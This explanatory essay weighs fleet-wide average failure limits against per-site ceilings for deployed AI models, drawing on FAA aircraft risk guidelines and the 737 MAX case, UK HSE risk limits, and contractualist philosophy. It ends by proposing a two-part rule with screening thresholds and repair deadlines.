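The two aircraft meet the fleet guideline only because they fly so little. Their passengers face a risk ten times the individual guideline. In the large fleet, each passenger's risk is a hundredth of the individual guideline, but the fleet's total expected harm is 15 times the fleet guideline.

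For accidents like these, the two guidelines are equally strict when the fleet has 200,000 flight hours left (0.02 divided by 1 in 10 million). That is about seven aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for ten years. Most airline fleets fly far more, so the fleet guideline is usually stricter. The individual guideline protects people on unusual aircraft.

A small clinic is in the same position as the two aircraft. If a model fails on 5% of the clinic's 1,000 uses a year, those 50 failures add little to a fleet total that may already be 10,000.

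### The 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor caused MCAS, part of the flight-control software, to push the nose down. The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7 reminding pilots how to respond, and finished its risk analysis on December 3, according to FlightGlobal.

The analysis assumed that the directive was in force, that Boeing had not fixed MCAS, and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. It projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths across a planned fleet of 4,800 aircraft in 30 years, according to the House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes for the US Congress.

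That was more than 750 times the fleet guideline of 0.02 weighted events then in force. The individual risk also exceeded its guideline, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software, which it expected to take until July 2019. On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, and the FAA then grounded the fleet. The two crashes killed 346 people.

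Aerospace America reports that the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision, saying the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough. His defense has some merit. A 30-year total isn't enough to decide whether to ground aircraft today, especially when most of the aircraft it covers haven't been built yet, and the method allows some risk while a manufacturer prepares a fix. But the projection of 15 crashes already included the benefit of the directive, so the directive could only be a stopgap.

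Both measures gave a warning, so choosing a different one wouldn't have helped. The mistake was judging that it was safe to wait. If the projected crashes are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, the 387 aircraft delivered by March 2019 would have had about one crash every 25 years. The second crash came about three months after the analysis. One crash is weak evidence about a rate, and the FAA may not have assumed an even spread, but the estimate was probably too low.

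The House committee thought the figure of one pilot in 100 was much too optimistic, because one of Boeing's test pilots had responded too slowly in a simulator. The calculation multiplies its inputs, so if one pilot in ten failed to respond correctly, the projection would rise to about 150 crashes.

The National Academies found in 2022 that FAA guidance compared only the best estimate of risk with the guidelines, not the range around it. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the review committee, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The National Academies want special care when the range crosses the guideline. This would apply to an AI site with one failure in 2,000 independent tests, because its observed rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit in the running example, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about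 0.24%.

The 2025 draft recommends recalculating the risk with high and low inputs when engineers rely on judgement, particularly if the result is above two-thirds of a guideline. It advises varying only one or two inputs, because setting them all to their worst values would produce unrealistic scenarios. That worry is fair, but the National Academies had already criticised varying one input at a time and asked for the combined effect of all the main uncertainties, which the draft doesn't require. A government inspector also told the FAA to review whether the guideline values still met its needs, and the FAA agreed, according to HSToday.

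### The argument for limiting total harm

Suppose an AI developer can make only one fix this year. One option would lower the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.08% at a hospital group with a million uses a year, which would prevent 200 failures. The other would lower it from 5% to 0.1% at a clinic with 1,000 uses, which would prevent 49. If each failure hurts one person equally badly, choosing the clinic means 151 more people get hurt.

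The economist John Harsanyi gave a version of this argument in the 1950s. If a patient didn't know which site would treat them and was equally likely to be the patient in any of the 1,001,000 uses, they would choose the first fix, because it lowers their own risk about four times as much. People who didn't know their own position and cared only about their chance of harm would therefore choose a fleet limit.

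Testing effort supports the same conclusion. A site with little traffic takes as many cases to test as a busy one, so an hour of an expert's time usually prevents more harm at the busy site.

The argument is weaker when the developer could afford both fixes. A company with billions of dollars in revenue more often has to choose between fixing the clinic and building a new feature than between helping two groups of patients. In that case, the goal of least total harm is a reason to spend more on safety and doesn't excuse the 5%.

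### The argument for limiting risk at each site

Patients at the clinic do know which site treats them, or could if someone told them. They face a 5% failure rate, and the improvement at the hospital group does not lower it. Nobody asked them whether they would accept a higher risk so that the average could fall faster.

A clinic could accept the risk on its patients' behalf if the model were still better than the alternative. To make that decision, it would need its own failure rate, which it can't get from a fleet average. If the average is weighted by traffic, the hospital group also counts 1,000 times as much as the clinic. The developer could then meet any fleet-average limit by satisfying a few large customers, and small customers would have no way to object.

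The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, limits risk to individuals for similar reasons. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear it for society's benefit. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

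These limits apply to a person's risk over a year, so a developer would have to convert its failure rate per use into a yearly risk per person. Suppose a hospital model checks ten drug doses a year for each patient and fails on 0.1% of them, and 1% of failures are fatal. Each patient's yearly risk of death is then 10 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which equals HSE's limit for the public. At the clinic with a 5% failure rate, the yearly risk would be 1 in 200.

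HSE has a separate criterion for *societal risk*, the risk of one accident that kills many people. It considers a single industrial activity intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. Like California's AI law, this criterion covers single events, so it would not count deaths spread over many hospitals, which the FAA's fleet risk would include.

### Do small risks to many people add up?

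Philosophers disagree about whether small gains to many people can outweigh one person's large loss. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon defends *contractualism*, the view that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Under contractualism, people may object only on their own behalf, so their complaints can't be added together.

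Scanlon's best-known example is Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon argues that they should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses nearly as much as Jones would.

This view is hard to apply to risks, because nearly every useful technology eventually kills someone. If that person's complaint outweighed any number of smaller benefits to others, we would have to give up air travel and most medicines.

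Johann Frick's solution in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) is to judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second leaves 999 children in 1,000 completely healthy but fails to save the other one. About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the second vaccine, yet it may give each child better prospects, and a parent deciding for one child could reasonably choose it. Frick concludes that doctors can justify it to everyone. If they knew in advance which 1,000 children would die, those children would have a much stronger complaint.

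This distinction matters for the fleet in which 990 sites fail on 0.01% of uses and ten fail on 5%. If nobody can tell beforehand which ten they will be, every site faces the same expected failure rate of 0.06%, and the developer can offer all of them the same justification for the release. Once monitoring has identified the ten, the developer can no longer offer them that justification. Frick's related test for policies that unfold in stages requires each stage to be justifiable, at that point, to the people it affects. A developer that knows about the ten sites and keeps the model running there unchanged would probably fail this test.

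A developer's decision not to measure its sites affects people unequally. Small and rural hospitals can already expect to be less like the test sites than large teaching hospitals are, so they could reasonably reject that decision. This is a reply to the objection that the argument rewards developers for not learning who has a complaint.

A harder objection arises when a developer must choose between two fixes, one that would lower a clinic patient's risk by 4.9 percentage points and one that would lower a hospital-group patient's by only 0.02. The clinic patient's claim is 245 times as strong, so on Frick's approach the clinic comes first, even if the hospital group has a billion uses and its fix would prevent 200,000 failures. Few people would accept this result. Frick doesn't present contractualism as the whole of morality and lets total welfare count too, which seems right. But this also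 means that a developer can't use the philosophical argument to decide how many failures elsewhere to accept for one clinic's safety.

### Is the site the right unit?

Every argument for limiting risk at each site, rather than only on average across the fleet, also supports limiting risk for each patient within a site. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 uses and ten failures, which is exactly the 0.1% limit. If all ten failures are among the 200 uses by patients who speak a minority language, the failure rate for those patients is 5%.

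Even the FAA's individual measure has this weakness. When a fault endangers only some of the people on an aircraft, engineers average the risk over everyone on board. If a fault kills the person in one particular seat once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft carries 100 people, the calculated individual risk is 1 in 100 million per hour. That is well within the guideline, even though the person in that seat faces ten times the risk the guideline allows.

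A separate guarantee for each individual doesn't work, because most people use a model too few times for its failure rate to be measured for them. Each patient also belongs to many groups at once, by age, language, illness and hospital, and the risk looks different for each group, so someone has to decide which groups to check.

The site is a sensible place to start because it has its own instructions, tools and staff, all of which can cause failures, and an operator who can change them or switch the model off. But it is a poor unit for protecting rare groups spread across the fleet. If each of 1,000 hospitals uses the model twice a year for patients with a rare disease, and the model fails in 10% of those uses, the fleet has 200 failures a year but each hospital has only about one every five years.

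The FAA's rule would cover both cases, because it applies to any group of flights with a known reason for higher risk. An airline's flights don't automatically count as such a group. An equivalent rule for AI would mean checking every site, plus any group of users the developer has reason to think the model serves badly.

### What a strict rule would do to small sites

If a developer had to prove a 0.1% failure rate at every site before launch, many small sites could never use the model. Suppose doctors at a rural clinic make a serious error in 2% of cases without the model and 0.5% with it. At 3,000 cases a year, the model would reduce serious errors from 60 to 15. A strict 0.1% rule would prevent the clinic from using the model, resulting in 45 more serious errors a year.

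The comparison depends on the 2% figure being accurate, and vendors have a strong incentive to overstate how badly people do without their product. A clinic's lack of specialists also doesn't justify selling it any product that is slightly better than nothing. Still, a safety rule for small sites should consider what care their patients would get otherwise.

One solution is that the rule could let a site use the model unless there is evidence that its failure rate is above a looser ceiling, instead of requiring evidence that the rate is below the limit. This would take less testing, because showing that a site's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, while checking whether it is far above 1% takes about 50 tests.

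Suppose an operator checks 50 independent cases and raises an alarm if it finds three or more failures.

| True failure rate at the site | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 89% |

This screen would catch most of the very bad sites and almost never flag a good one. But a site at twice the ceiling would usually pass, so the developer couldn't call the result a guarantee. At two minutes a case, screening all 1,000 sites would take about 1,700 hours, less than a year's work for one person.

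### Who can detect, prevent and pay?

The problem with a fleet limit is different: nobody may be responsible for meeting it. Suppose the limit is 10,000 failures a year and the fleet has 12,000, spread evenly across 1,000 operators. Each operator can argue that it causes only 0.1% of the failures, so stopping would barely reduce the total. The developer can argue that the operators chose how to use the model. Unless the rule specifies who must reduce the failures, both arguments hold and the fleet stays over its limit.

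It makes sense to assign each risk to whoever can reduce it at the lowest cost, as the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for accidents in general.

| Failure | Who can detect it | Who can prevent it | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare, at any site | The developer, using data from all sites | The developer | The developer |
| Common at one site because of its instructions | The operator, by checking its own cases | The operator, with test cases from the developer | The operator or its insurer |
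| Common in a rare group spread over many sites | The developer, if operators share results | The developer, or operators that send these cases to a person | The developer |
| The same fault at every site at once | Any operator may notice, but only the developer can see the full extent | The developer | The developer and its insurers, then perhaps the state |

Insurers often exclude the shared failures in the last row. The second row is also complicated because a small clinic may be unable to test its instructions or pay for the harm. If the developer knows that certain instructions cause failures but doesn't warn operators, it should share the cost.

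Aviation avoids some of this confusion because the regulator, the FAA, calculates risk for the whole fleet, often with the manufacturer's data. It can then order every airline to carry out the fix. Even so, the National Academies found that no explicit agreement required manufacturers and airlines to supply data for the calculation on time. No regulator does this calculation for AI models, and developers often can't see what happened after an operator used a model's answer.

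### A fleet limit with a ceiling for every site

A two-part rule would combine a strict limit on the fleet's average failure rate with a looser limit on each site's rate. In the running example, the limits might be 0.1% for the fleet and 1% for each site. The fleet with ten sites at 5% would meet the first limit but break the second.

The ceiling leaves room for sites to differ. Up to 100 of the 1,000 sites could be at 1% if the others never failed, so a hospital with harder cases could stay in the fleet. If the ceiling were as low as the fleet limit, the rule would become a strict per-site guarantee and require as much testing as one. A ceiling of 20% would take little testing to check but would protect hardly anyone.

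The right ceiling depends on the harm. For an assistant that drafts letters, 1% might be fine. For the dose-checking model described above, 1% would mean a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for each patient, ten times HSE's limit for the public. The developer shouldn't choose the ceiling alone, because it saves money if the ceiling is high and doesn't bear the risk.

The FAA's steps for individual risk, each ten times the last, could be a model for enforcing a ceiling without switching the AI model off as soon as a problem appears. If a site's rate appears to be above 0.1%, an AI version could require an investigation; above 1%, a human check of every answer; and above 10%, a halt at that site. The rates that call for the strongest response are also the easiest to detect.

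A rule also needs a deadline for repairs, which the FAA method sets by limiting the harm expected before the fix is complete. The draft allows up to three expected deaths on larger aircraft, or one if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident. If engineers expect 0.9 deaths in the next 90 days, they have roughly 300 days before the expected total reaches three. The FAA describes this as a maximum and still wants the fix as soon as reasonably practical.

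An AI developer could adopt a similar allowance, such as 200 extra failures per fault. A fault that causes 20 failures a day across the fleet would then need a fix within ten days. But the clinic with a 5% failure rate has only about one failure a week, so under the fleet allowance alone its patients could wait four years for a fix. If the developer also limited the failure rate at any single site to 1%, the clinic would need a person to check every answer as soon as anyone found the problem.
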